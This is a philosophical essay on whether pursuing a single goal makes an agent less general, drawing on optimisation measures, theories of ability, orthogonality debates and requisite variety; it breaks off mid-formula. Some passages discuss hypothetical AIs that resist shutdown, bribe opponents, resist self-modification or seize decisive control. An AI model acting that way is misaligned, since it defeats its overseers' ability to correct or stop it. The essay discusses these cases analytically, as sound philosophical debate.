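# Does Steering the World into Fewer States Make an Agent Less General?

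## What can narrow: the world, an agent's skills, or its capacity to learn

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a world state is a complete description of the world at a moment, usually leaving out the agent's own internals. An optimiser is a system that reliably pushes the world into a small set of states that rank high by some goal. Pursuing a goal therefore tends to rule out futures that were possible before. This might suggest that an agent devoted to one goal has fewer options than it would otherwise have, and so is less general.

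A chess game that ends in checkmate shows why that step needs checking. No legal moves remain, but the winner is as skilled as she was a minute earlier and could learn bridge just as quickly. Someone who has spent thirty years on chess alone, however, may have let other skills lapse and may be slower to learn new ones. Telling these cases apart requires some account of what optimisation narrows, and separate names for the other things that might narrow with it.

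### Optimisation as hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, describes optimisation as hitting a small target in a large space. His example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would make a car. Planning is similar. In chess, a position usually offers many legal moves but few winning ones.

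Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the picture into a number. It takes two ingredients, a preference ordering over outcomes and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. With finitely many outcomes, counting will do. Take the outcome the agent achieved, count every outcome at least as good, divide by the total number of outcomes, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

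optimisation in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

The outcomes in the numerator serve as the target set, the states that count as achieving the goal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, the best and the second-best, so the share is 2/8, or one quarter. Since −log₂(1/4) is 2, the agent exerted 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth-best 1 and the worst 0. Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

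This score depends only on how outcomes are ranked. The second-best outcome earns 2 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the third. The 2023 review tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, but does not settle on a way to do so.

A target set can be small in this sense and still contain a great many states. Yudkowsky observes that when someone plays against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, it is much easier to predict that the machine will win than to predict the final position. A vast number of final positions are wins for Deep Blue, and the goal does not determine which one occurs.

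The number of bits depends heavily on how one counts outcomes. Suppose the worst of the eight outcomes is "the building burns down", and we split it into nine kinds of fire. There are now sixteen outcomes, so the agent's score rises from 2 bits to 3, even though its result is the same and still second-best. With infinitely many outcomes, counting doesn't work and one has to choose a measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests using a default probability distribution, which gives the chance of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

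That repair shifts the difficulty to choosing the default. A commenter on the review remarked that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one counts as more bits of optimisation in the desert. The commenter argued that working out those default probabilities is most of the problem of saying what makes a task hard. The commenter also imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. By a simple count of outcomes, pressing the first button is vastly more optimisation, though it is no harder to press.

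The two buttons matter for the question of generality because they show that the bits measure where the world ended up, relative to an ordering and a baseline, rather than what the agent can do. A thermostat that never misses its target might score as many bits on a given afternoon as a person who can run a hospital, even though the person has far more skills. Yudkowsky also separates the two. He ends *Measuring Optimization Power* by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in a reply beneath the post he declines to equate intelligence with the bits a system scores in some arbitrary domain.

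Steering the world into "fewer states" narrows the variables that the optimiser's goal concerns, but it does not shrink the total number of physical possibilities. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose setting will decide whether the world survives, and an observer who does not know which way it is set. Forcing the switch to the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, it also adds at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat, whose state does not matter to the goal.

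A small target also need not limit what an agent can do afterwards. Checkmate is a small target that ends the game. Having a million pounds in the bank is also a small target, but reaching it makes most of the other things a person might want easier to get. How much an agent can still do after reaching its target is therefore a separate quantity from the target's size, and it needs its own name.

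### Three things that can shrink

*Environment option value* is how much an agent could still achieve from the present state, averaged over a range of possible goals. If A(g, s) stands for how far the agent could get with goal g starting from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(g) for the weight one gives to that goal, then

option value of s = sum over goals of w(g) × A(g, s)

with weights that add up to 1. Suppose our chess player, one move from mate, could instead have resigned, taken her opponent's last pawn or promoted a pawn of her own. Treat these as four goals with equal weight. Before the move she could achieve any one of them, so every A is 1 and the average is 1. After the mate, one goal stands at 1 and the other three at 0, and the average has dropped to a quarter. The size of the drop depends on the weights: put all of them on winning and the mate costs nothing. It also depends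 on how much of the world one includes. On the board alone the collapse is nearly total. Add the table, the box of pieces and a willing opponent, and she can have a fresh game in two minutes.

We can test for a loss of this kind by putting the same agent, with the same skills, first in the earlier state and then in the later one, giving it the same weighted list of goals each time, and comparing how well it does on average. Two formal measures of this kind are POWER, the average value an optimal agent could obtain from a state across many reward functions, and empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations.

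An agent's *repertoire* is the set of tasks it could carry out now if it had the opportunity. The test reverses the previous one by holding the opportunity fixed and comparing the agent with its earlier self. We set up the board again on the same terms, without coaching the player in between, and see whether she plays as well as she did. If she needs lessons to regain her old strength, she had lost the skill, and her recovery is evidence about how well she learns. If an agent isn't doing something, that doesn't show that its repertoire has shrunk, since it may have had no occasion to do it. A repertoire can also shrink when opportunities are plentiful. A woman who last played at school may find forty free boards at a club but have forgotten every opening she knew.

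*Learning capacity* is how readily an agent can acquire skills it does not yet have. To test it, one gives the agent a fixed amount of teaching and practice on a task it cannot do and measures how far it gets. One then compares the result with how the agent did earlier, or how an untouched copy of it does, on an equally unfamiliar task. This is the trickiest of the tests because old skills help with new ones. If a chess player makes quick progress at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, that may reflect what she already knew rather than a high capacity to learn. A complete lack of learning capacity is easier to recognise. A chess program that its makers have stopped training and that cannot update itself keeps all its skills but has no capacity to learn new ones.

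*Generality* means breadth of competence across tasks and environments. The word may refer to an agent's repertoire, its learning capacity or both, and a claim about generality is hard to assess until its author says which. Environment option value is neither of these, so inferring a less general agent from lost options requires a premise that connects the state of the world to the state of the agent. If the only connection is the word "options", which means open futures in the premise and skills in the conclusion, the argument is an equivocation and its conclusion does not follow.

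### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers have long distinguished what someone is able to do from what the circumstances allow. Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) describes three senses of "he can" identified by J. L. Austin: he has the ability, whether or not he has the opportunity; he has the opportunity, whether or not he has the ability; or he has both, which Austin called the "all-in" sense. A British citizen can apply for a passport in the opportunity sense even if he is unable to complete the form. Kittle also quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says he is able to golf but not just now, because he is in his office. Being in his office removes his opportunity to golf but not his ability, so he still differs from someone who never learned the game.

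The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) draws the same distinction using the example of a trained tennis player. She has the *specific* ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a ball and racquet. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but still has the *general* ability to serve. Repertoire corresponds to the general ability. Forcing mate removes the specific ability to make another move in that game, but not the general ability to play chess.

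"General" is an awkward word here because readers may take it to mean breadth. Kittle separates the two meanings with an example of four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs something classical, and Margot can use any music. When no music is playing, none of them can memorise the pack, but all four still have the ability. Margot's ability covers a wider range of conditions than Marvin's. Kittle reserves "generic" for this kind of breadth, and argues that it varies independently of whether anyone currently has an opportunity. A description of a repertoire should therefore include conditions as well as tasks, so that Marvin's failure without his song isn't mistaken for a lost ability.

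The encyclopedia entry also describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, which helps show whether a loss is in the agent or its surroundings. An agent has its *narrow* abilities in virtue of its internal constitution, so two intrinsic duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same ones. *Wide* abilities also depend on the agent's surroundings. Suppose the chess player sits at the finished game and an exact duplicate sits at a fresh board. Their narrow abilities are identical, so any difference in what they can do comes from where they are sitting.

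Repertoire does not cover everything philosophers discuss as ability. The encyclopedia entry also considers a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically able to ski but can still teach others how. On the repertoire test she has lost skiing, since putting her on a slope would not bring it back. She may well have kept the ability to teach it, and philosophers dispute whether she still "knows how" to ski.

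Kittle lists Anthony Kenny among the philosophers sympathetic to Austin's division. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013), Kenny argues that an ability is distinct from its possessor, from its exercise and from its vehicle, the physical part or feature that enables the possessor to exercise it. The brake mechanism, for example, is the vehicle of a car's ability to slow down. Kenny describes a recurrent temptation to reduce abilities to their exercises, and says Hume gave in to it. Applied to the chess player, that reduction would imply that her skill vanished with the last legal move. In *Abilities, Faculties, Powers, and Dispositions* (1989), Kenny also warns against treating an ability as a kind of substance. That warning bears on the idea that a goal "uses up" options, which makes most sense if options are a stock that the agent carries and depletes. On Kenny's scheme, closing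 off the world removes occasions to exercise an ability, but removing the ability itself would presumably require a change in its vehicle.

### Being able to learn and having learned

Besides ability and opportunity, there is a third term, the capacity to learn, which comes from Aristotle. In *De Anima* (book II, chapter 5), he distinguishes two ways of being a potential knower. Any human being is a potential knower by belonging to a kind of creature that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is one in a different way, because they can call the knowledge to mind at will, "so long as nothing external hinders him". Both are only potential knowers, unlike someone who is actually considering a particular letter A at this moment. Similarly, a child and an adult of the right age are both potentially generals, but in different ways. Aristotle remarks that the difference between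 the two potentialities has no name, though the boundary between them is clear enough.

The learner in this scheme has something like learning capacity, and the trained grammarian has something like a repertoire. The proviso about external hindrance is where the environment comes in. Aristotle also holds that the two transitions differ in kind. Learning alters a person. Using what one has learned does not, or at least not in the same sense, and it would be odd to call a builder "altered" whenever he builds. If that is right, exercising a skill in the service of a goal is not in itself a way of losing it. (The builder may of course get better with practice, or wear out his back. Those are further effects, and one has to go and look for them.)

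Still, Aristotle's first potentiality corresponds only loosely to learning capacity. Every human has first potentiality as a member of the species, whereas learning capacity varies in degree between individuals and can fall within one lifetime. Kenny comes closer in one respect when he calls the mind a "second-order ability", a capacity to acquire intellectual abilities such as the mastery of a language. But this too mainly describes what kind of thing a mind is, and it gives no scale for comparing how readily different agents acquire abilities.

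An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrated all three ideas with one sentence. "She can understand French" may express a competence. Adding "provided she takes classes" makes it express a potentiality, and adding "now that she's awake" instead makes it express an opportunity. These correspond well to repertoire, learning capacity and environment option value, respectively, except that being awake is a condition of the woman rather than the world around her.

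In political philosophy, Martha Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), using a term she traces to Aristotle in *Capabilities and Human Rights* (1997). *Basic* capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development and training possible. *Internal* capabilities are developed traits and skills, such as the sewing and political skills that Vasanti, a woman from the Indian state of Gujarat, has acquired. *Combined* capabilities are internal capabilities together with the social, political and economic conditions in which a person can choose to use them. If a state educates its citizens to argue about politics but represses free speech, they have the internal capability without the combined one.

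Internal capabilities are a fair match for repertoire, though Nussbaum also counts health and self-confidence among them. Basic capabilities match learning capacity less well, because learning capacity is not simply innate: people can learn how to study. Nussbaum also warns against reading basic capabilities as pure potential, because nutrition and experience before birth already shape them. Combined capability does not measure the environment alone, because it includes the person's skills. Both a censor and a bad school can lower it, so a fall in combined capability does not show which was responsible. A writer who used "options" in this combined sense could switch from describing the world to describing the agent without noticing. Nussbaum also insists that capabilities differ in quality and that putting them on a single numerical scale distorts them. Environment option value is such a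 scale, and any arbitrariness in the choice of goals and weights affects it.

Nussbaum does not regard the line between internal and combined capabilities as sharp. She writes that people usually acquire an internal capability by some kind of functioning, and may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. If the authorities barred a player from chess for twenty years, for example, the player would probably come back weaker. Losing options in the world can therefore cause an agent to lose skills over time, through lack of practice. The repertoire test would show no loss on the day of the ban, but might show a considerable one twenty years later.

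## The case that pursuing one goal makes an agent less general

A player barred from chess for twenty years may lose her skill because the world has closed to her, but the loss is slow and she could prevent it by practising at home. The option-loss argument is more ambitious. It tries to get from the pursuit of a goal to a less general agent directly, with no decades of idleness in between:

1. An agent that pursues one goal steers the world into a small set of states, and the better it is at this, the smaller the set.
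2. Steering the world into a small set of states removes options.
3. An agent with fewer options is less general.
4. So an agent that pursues one goal becomes less general, and the more so the better it pursues the goal.

This argument is a reconstruction. The writers who defend something like its conclusion don't lay it out in these steps, and several of them reach it by a different argument.

The word "options" changes meaning between steps 2 and 3. In step 2, options are futures that could still come about. In step 3, they must be things the agent can do or learn to do, because that is what generality consists of. If "options" means possible futures in both steps, step 3 implies that a chess player becomes less general when she checkmates her opponent. If it means abilities in both, step 2 is false as stated, because moving a piece does not remove any of the player's skills.

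A defender can do better by adding a premise between them:

2a. An agent that closes off futures in pursuit of one goal also loses skills, or some of its capacity to learn.

The argument then no longer relies on a double meaning, so whether it succeeds depends on whether 2a is true. The way a goal restricts what an agent thinks about could support 2a, as could what happens to single-minded agents in competition. Some writers don't use 2a and instead define intelligence partly in terms of open futures or open-mindedness about goals.

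### A goal as a limit on exploration

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) contains the published sentence closest to the slide from step 2 to step 3. It is a philosophical paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. Discussing theories in which an agent acts to increase some value, such as a reward signal, Weinbaum and Veitas write that value guides the agent but also limits it, because once the agent has achieved or maximised it, "the potential of the agent for further exploration is exhausted".

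"Potential" here could refer to an agent's reason to explore or to its ability to explore. An agent that has all the reward it can get has no reason to explore further, but it may still be as able to as ever. The sentence doesn't settle which meaning is intended, but the surrounding argument doesn't depend on the agent losing its ability, so it would be unfair to accuse Weinbaum and Veitas of equivocating. A reader who took the sentence as proof that maximisers lose their capacities would be confusing the two meanings.

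They mainly criticize Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They object that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that an intelligence that only works on problems given to it is partial. They also consider whether a "universal goal" covering every other goal could restore full generality, but reject the idea as absurd because whatever the agent did for one part of the goal would harm another part. This is right about what an agent can bring about in a single world, but it doesn't count against the definition, which concerns how well the agent would do in each environment separately, just as a cook can know how to boil and fry eggs even though she can't serve the same egg both ways.

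Weinbaum and Veitas replace the definition with a process they call *open-ended intelligence*, in which many interacting elements gradually coordinate and form new individuals. This is how, in their view, agents with goals come to exist. One of their examples is a market. Buyers and sellers first agree on different prices for the same good in different places, and as information spreads, the prices converge on a value that nobody set in advance. They find the same kind of process in evolution, brain development and bee hives. They consider the process truly general because no prior goal directs it, but they admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure it.

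This makes generality a feature of the process that produces agents. The theory does not settle whether an agent produced this way with one fixed goal would have a broad or narrow repertoire. The part that applies to agents is the idea that general intelligence includes finding problems as well as solving them, but an agent with a single final goal still has plenty of problems to find. For example, an agent that wanted only paperclips would have to discover for itself that its steel supply was about to fail.

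### Defining intelligence as keeping futures open

A more direct link between open futures and intelligence comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which many different futures are possible. They start with a quantity called causal path entropy:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

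Here X is the present state of the system, which fixes its starting point x(0), and x(t) is one path it might follow over the next stretch of time, of length τ. Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability of that path, the integral runs over all possible paths, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. The entropy is high when the system could go many ways with similar probability. If there were just two equally likely paths it would be k_B ln 2, or about 0.69 k_B, and with four it would be about 1.39 k_B. The force then points in whichever direction this entropy rises fastest:

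F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇_X S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀

The constant T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strongly the force pushes.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force's effect on four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and kept it there, because an upright pole can easily move to any other angle. The other two simulations imitated experiments on animals. In one, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the other, two discs in separate compartments pushed down together on the handles of a string and pulled an object within reach of both. Nobody had specified any of these results as a goal. However, the force had to be strong enough to outweigh the system's own dynamics, and τ had to be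 long enough, for example, for the pole to swing through half a circle.

The paper suggests this as a general model of adaptive behaviour, in which agents maximise the diversity of future paths "of their worlds". Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reports a wider conjecture that intelligent behaviour in general arises from agents trying to secure their future freedom of action.

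If someone turns the conjecture into a definition, so that intelligence means keeping futures open, then an agent that closes futures off is less intelligent by definition. This makes the option-loss argument valid, but only because the definition already contains its conclusion. The definition also has strange implications. A chess player who can checkmate in one move but moves her king around instead keeps far more futures open than a player who checkmates, yet few people would call her the better player, let alone the more intelligent one.

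As a conjecture about where intelligent behaviour comes from, the idea gives the option-loss argument little support. Path entropy describes a system's current state, so it can fall almost to zero while the agent's skills stay the same. The simulations also fit badly with the claim that a single objective makes behaviour narrow, since "raise path entropy" is a single objective and it produced balancing, tool use and cooperation. The cart even raised path entropy by steering the pole into upright, nearly still states, which are a tiny fraction of the angles and speeds a pole can have.

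### From optimal to predictable to unfree

Kapelko (2026) describes a different kind of loss in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*. The paper uses two definitions of an agent. Under the first, no short formula can describe an agent's behaviour, so its history must keep generating new information. Under the second, an agent is an optimiser that can tolerate short-term difficulties for the sake of long-term goals. Together, these definitions seem to produce a paradox. An ideal optimiser always acts rationally, and therefore predictably, but predictable behaviour is computable and loses its complexity, so the ideal agent is not free.

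Kapelko rejects this result. He identifies the agent with its accumulated experience instead of its source code, so an observer would need the whole record of the agent's past, as well as the formula by which it optimises, to predict it.

A simpler reply is to reject the inference that a rational agent must be predictable. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. Similarly, he can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, but he can predict that Kasparov will beat a lesser grandmaster.

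Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains how you can predict the outcome of a chess game without predicting the moves that lead to it. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself, so a weaker player can't predict them all. The entry then imagines RandomBlue, a player that picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's options. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that you missed something and that your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner.

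For a weaker observer, then, better optimisation makes the result easier to predict but often makes the actions harder to predict. Arbital notes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where we may already know the best play. Deep Blue is a computer, so its moves are computable in the strict sense, but this doesn't affect the point, and it never stopped Deep Blue from playing well.

Even a sound version of the paradox would be about freedom, and it would need another premise to show anything about generality. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a thermostat set to 20°C has the same pattern as Kasparov. We can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat's actions are hard to predict even though it can do very few things. Kapelko's remedy doesn't link freedom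 to generality either. A machine that only recorded the weather would build up a long, unpredictable history while still doing only one thing.

### What a single goal does to an agent's search

Heylighen (2026) makes a better case for premise 2a in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. The argument is about how an agent thinks, so the fact that a chess player keeps their skill after checkmate does not answer it.

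Heylighen imagines a developer who forces a large language model to maximise a strict utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. In this case the score is the number of paperclips. The model would rule out in advance any line of thought that didn't contribute directly to the score. He thinks this would make it less creative and adaptive, and so less intelligent, even at making paperclips.

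Heylighen's deeper worry is the *frame problem*: an agent in a realistic world can't examine everything that might be relevant. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, chess allows roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of play (30⁶⁰), more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. Living things cope because evolution has given them many "vicarious selectors", internal stand-ins for natural selection that pick out what deserves attention. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks language models absorb something similar from human writing. A strict maximiser would ignore every selector except its utility function, so it would again have too many possibilities to examine. To remove the obstacles to paperclip production, it would first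 have to make an endless list of them, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

This premise is independent and doesn't rely on an ambiguity in the word "options". But a utility function ranks outcomes without specifying how to search for them. A player who also wants to play beautifully and be kind to her opponent faces the same 30⁶⁰ sequences as the strict maximiser, and she couldn't examine them all either. Agents cope with that many sequences by using good shortcuts, and an agent with one goal can use them too.

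Heylighen accepts that traditional problem-solving programs avoided the explosion with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but he objects that most heuristics work for only one kind of problem. The general-purpose one, hill-climbing, repeatedly takes the step that looks best, so it needs a local way to judge which steps are promising. But those local judgments can also serve a single final goal. A chess program, for example, can score positions by material and king safety and use those scores only to win.

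His own account of evolution is similar. He describes the selectors as proxies for fitness, so many local judgements serve one overall criterion. He would reply that no organism calculates its fitness, and that its selectors often conflict. Fear may overrule hunger when a twig cracks, for instance, and he regards such conflicts as a source of robustness. This is a good argument against an agent that consults only its utility function at every step of its thinking. It doesn't apply to an agent with one final goal and a varied set of learned habits for deciding what to look at. The goal might not continue to control so many half-independent habits, but the agent's skills could be very broad whether or not it did.

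If a paperclip maximiser ignores an idea that would have led to more paperclips, it has failed by its own standard. Since it can't know beforehand which ideas will pay off, it has reason to spend some effort on ideas with no obvious use. A developer might still build a maximiser that ignores such ideas. Training a model hard on one score could weaken the habits that made it flexible, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Obstacles such as rust, termites and power cuts also give a paperclip maker reasons to learn some chemistry, biology and electrical engineering, much as the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety would lead one to expect.

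### Whether a general intelligence must question its goal

Another argument is that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a forum post from 2023, imagines giving every algorithm that could run on finite hardware a robot body in a simulated Earth, then picking the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. The post argues that the winner would not question or rewrite its goal, because doing so would result in fewer paperclips, and that it would therefore lack doubt, self-reflection, ethical understanding and a coherent view of its place in the world. It concludes that the winner would be a collection of specialised systems rather than an AGI.

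A commenter replied that most people use "AGI" for a system that can solve many problems in many environments, and a system that can't question its final goal could still meet that definition. The post's author can use the term more strictly, but requiring an AGI to be able to question its final goal settles the matter by definition. The commenter also made the stronger claim that reasoning about goals "is more about goals than about general-purpose reasoning".

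The post also makes an argument that depends less on definitions. Limiting an agent's doubt might leave a blind spot that affects the rest of its thinking. In the discussion, the author predicts that an army of specialised robots would generally lose to an army of truly general ones, because intelligence helps in unforeseen ways. If so, the contest to produce paperclips on a simulated Earth has been misjudged. Unforeseen advantages would count in such a long task, and an algorithm with broad intelligence would beat the collection of specialists.

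Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give a more careful version. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens human survival as resting on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They argue that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, from *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it, to *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the standard argument has the same type of fault as the option-loss argument, in which a different word changes meaning between steps 2 and 3.

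They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence is general, they argue, an intelligent agent should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, and orthogonality looks doubtful. If intelligence is merely instrumental, they find it hard to see how a program for playing Go would take account of anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to widen its *frame*, the range of things it treats as relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

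Defenders of the standard argument suppose that a vastly improved Go program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop there, and why it couldn't also realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. If they are right, an agent that never revises its goal is missing part of general intelligence. This conclusion rests on a premise about what thinking broadly involves, not on how many futures the agent closes off.

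Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that "accessible" is ambiguous too. A thought is *weakly* accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and *strongly* accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent Go player can consider anything a human can, so every thought on the list is weakly accessible to it. Strong access to more thoughts is not always a mark of intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" just means fewer wins at Go, killing everyone has no negative utility for this agent as long as the number of wins stays the same, and the agent is right not to conclude otherwise.

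Häggström also explains why an agent might reflect on its goal and keep it. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge both goals by its present one, asking which would lead to more paperclips. Usually it would keep its present goal. But Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it does, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. This is still instrumental reasoning, and Häggström doubts that any aspect of intelligence falls outside it.

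Generality requires only weak accessibility. We could ask the paperclip maximiser to write the best case it can that paperclips are worthless, and compare the result with a good moral philosopher's. If it did as well, ethical reasoning would be in its repertoire, whatever it did afterwards. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum discussion in which the paper's authors took part, a commenter similarly argues that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

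Another participant offers AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a theoretical agent that would be superintelligent and keep its goal, though it would need far too much computation to build. The reply is that AIXI-tl can't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show that goals stay stable when an agent reasons about them. That is a fair defence of Müller and Cannon, but AIXI-tl would still be highly competent across environments without questioning its goals, which counts against the view that breadth requires such questioning. Andrew Wiles, a human example from the same discussion, held to the goal of proving Fermat's Last Theorem for years and could presumably reflect on whether to go on.

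Häggström acknowledges a gap in his defence. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn, and learning them might compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. If it held, though, the paperclip maximiser would probably give up its goal, and he concedes that his reply was slightly circular because it assumed that stable final goals are possible. But this still wouldn't support the option-loss argument, because it would mean that highly intelligent agents don't keep goals like making paperclips, not that pursuing such a goal takes away any of their skills.

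### Whether competition weeds out narrow goals

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, makes a more limited claim. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, but argues that such an agent is an unlikely outcome once AI systems compete and improve themselves. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that very few pairings of high intelligence with a motivation are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any motivation. The 2026 essay accepts the first claim and argues against the second.

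The premise is that competition favours agents whose goals lead naturally to more intelligence and more options. An agent with a "dumb" goal, such as making paperclips, has extra work to do. It must preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, keep putting paperclips above everything else after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake would not have this extra work and might outcompete it.

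The essay does not estimate how large the disadvantages are, and the rivals may share them, since "intelligence" is hardly easier than "paperclip" to translate from one theory of the world to the next. The essay also accepts that the paperclip maximiser would learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to dominate. It therefore treats a single-goal agent as having a very wide range of abilities, and questions instead whether such an agent would last.

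A paperclip maximiser might last if it gained decisive control before selection could act, because it would have no rivals left. The essay calls this the real crux. It answers that keeping control would remain a very hard problem, because the agent would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully model. If so, the paperclip maximiser would always need broad abilities. The essay says evidence against its view would include capable models that preserve the literal targets of their training through major changes in how they understand the world, or agents with rigid, narrow targets that routinely beat agents optimising for intelligence in complex environments.

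A commenter suggested that ants are already something like the second case, because they do extremely well by being finely tuned to their surroundings. The commenter added that software agents that copied themselves easily and borrowed useful mechanisms from one another might beat much cleverer ones through speed, numbers and variety. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. If the commenter is right, competition can produce narrow agents, but it would do so by favoring specialists that are easy to copy, whether or not they had a single goal.

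## The case that a narrow goal leaves the agent's generality intact

Ants do well with few skills because they mostly face the same few problems. An agent that has to hold the world to a small target against many kinds of interference faces more varied problems. Ross Ashby worked out in the 1950s how many responses such an agent needs, in his *law of requisite variety*. If it takes many responses to secure a few outcomes, then narrowing the world may require a broader agent, which is the opposite of what the option-loss argument concludes.

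### How many responses a small target takes

Suppose something knocks a dial to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and an agent sees the position and turns the dial back by some number of clicks. If the agent can only leave the dial alone, the dial can end up in any of the eight positions. If the agent can turn it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 clicks, it can bring positions 0 to 3 to 0 and positions 4 to 7 to 4, which leaves two outcomes. If it can turn the dial back by anything from 0 to 7 clicks, it can bring every position to 0.

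In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses: 8/1, 8/4 and 8/8 for the dial. If we measure each kind of variety as a logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Suppose a regulator is trying to control a set of "essential variables" and has four possible responses (2 bits) to eight possible disturbances (3 bits). At least 1 bit of variety then reaches the essential variables. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls it somewhat counterintuitive that a regulator needs a large variety of actions to ensure a small variety of outcomes.

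The law assumes that any one response leads to different outcomes for different disturbances. The dial meets this condition, since turning it back by two takes 5 to 3 and 6 to 4, and never takes two positions to the same place. The agent must also know which response suits which disturbance. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) identifies how we count disturbances as the key assumption in real-world uses of the law. No two showers are alike, but one umbrella deals with nearly all of them, so we should count disturbances separately only when they need different responses.

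An agent can also have many responses without being able to do many tasks. Someone who can turn a dial eight ways has eight responses but only one skill. The law implies a broad range of skills only when the disturbances differ enough to need different skills. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) applies the law to general intelligence in a similar way, arguing that a system whose outputs are much less varied than its environment's inputs will struggle to achieve precise outcomes.

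### What an agent can do without looking

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound on how much it helps a controller to know the state of the system. They measure uncertainty about that state as entropy. Two equally likely states make 1 bit, four make 2 and eight make 3. Control is *open-loop* when the controller acts without regard to the state, as a handbrake does, and *closed-loop* when it measures the state first. The bound is

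ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

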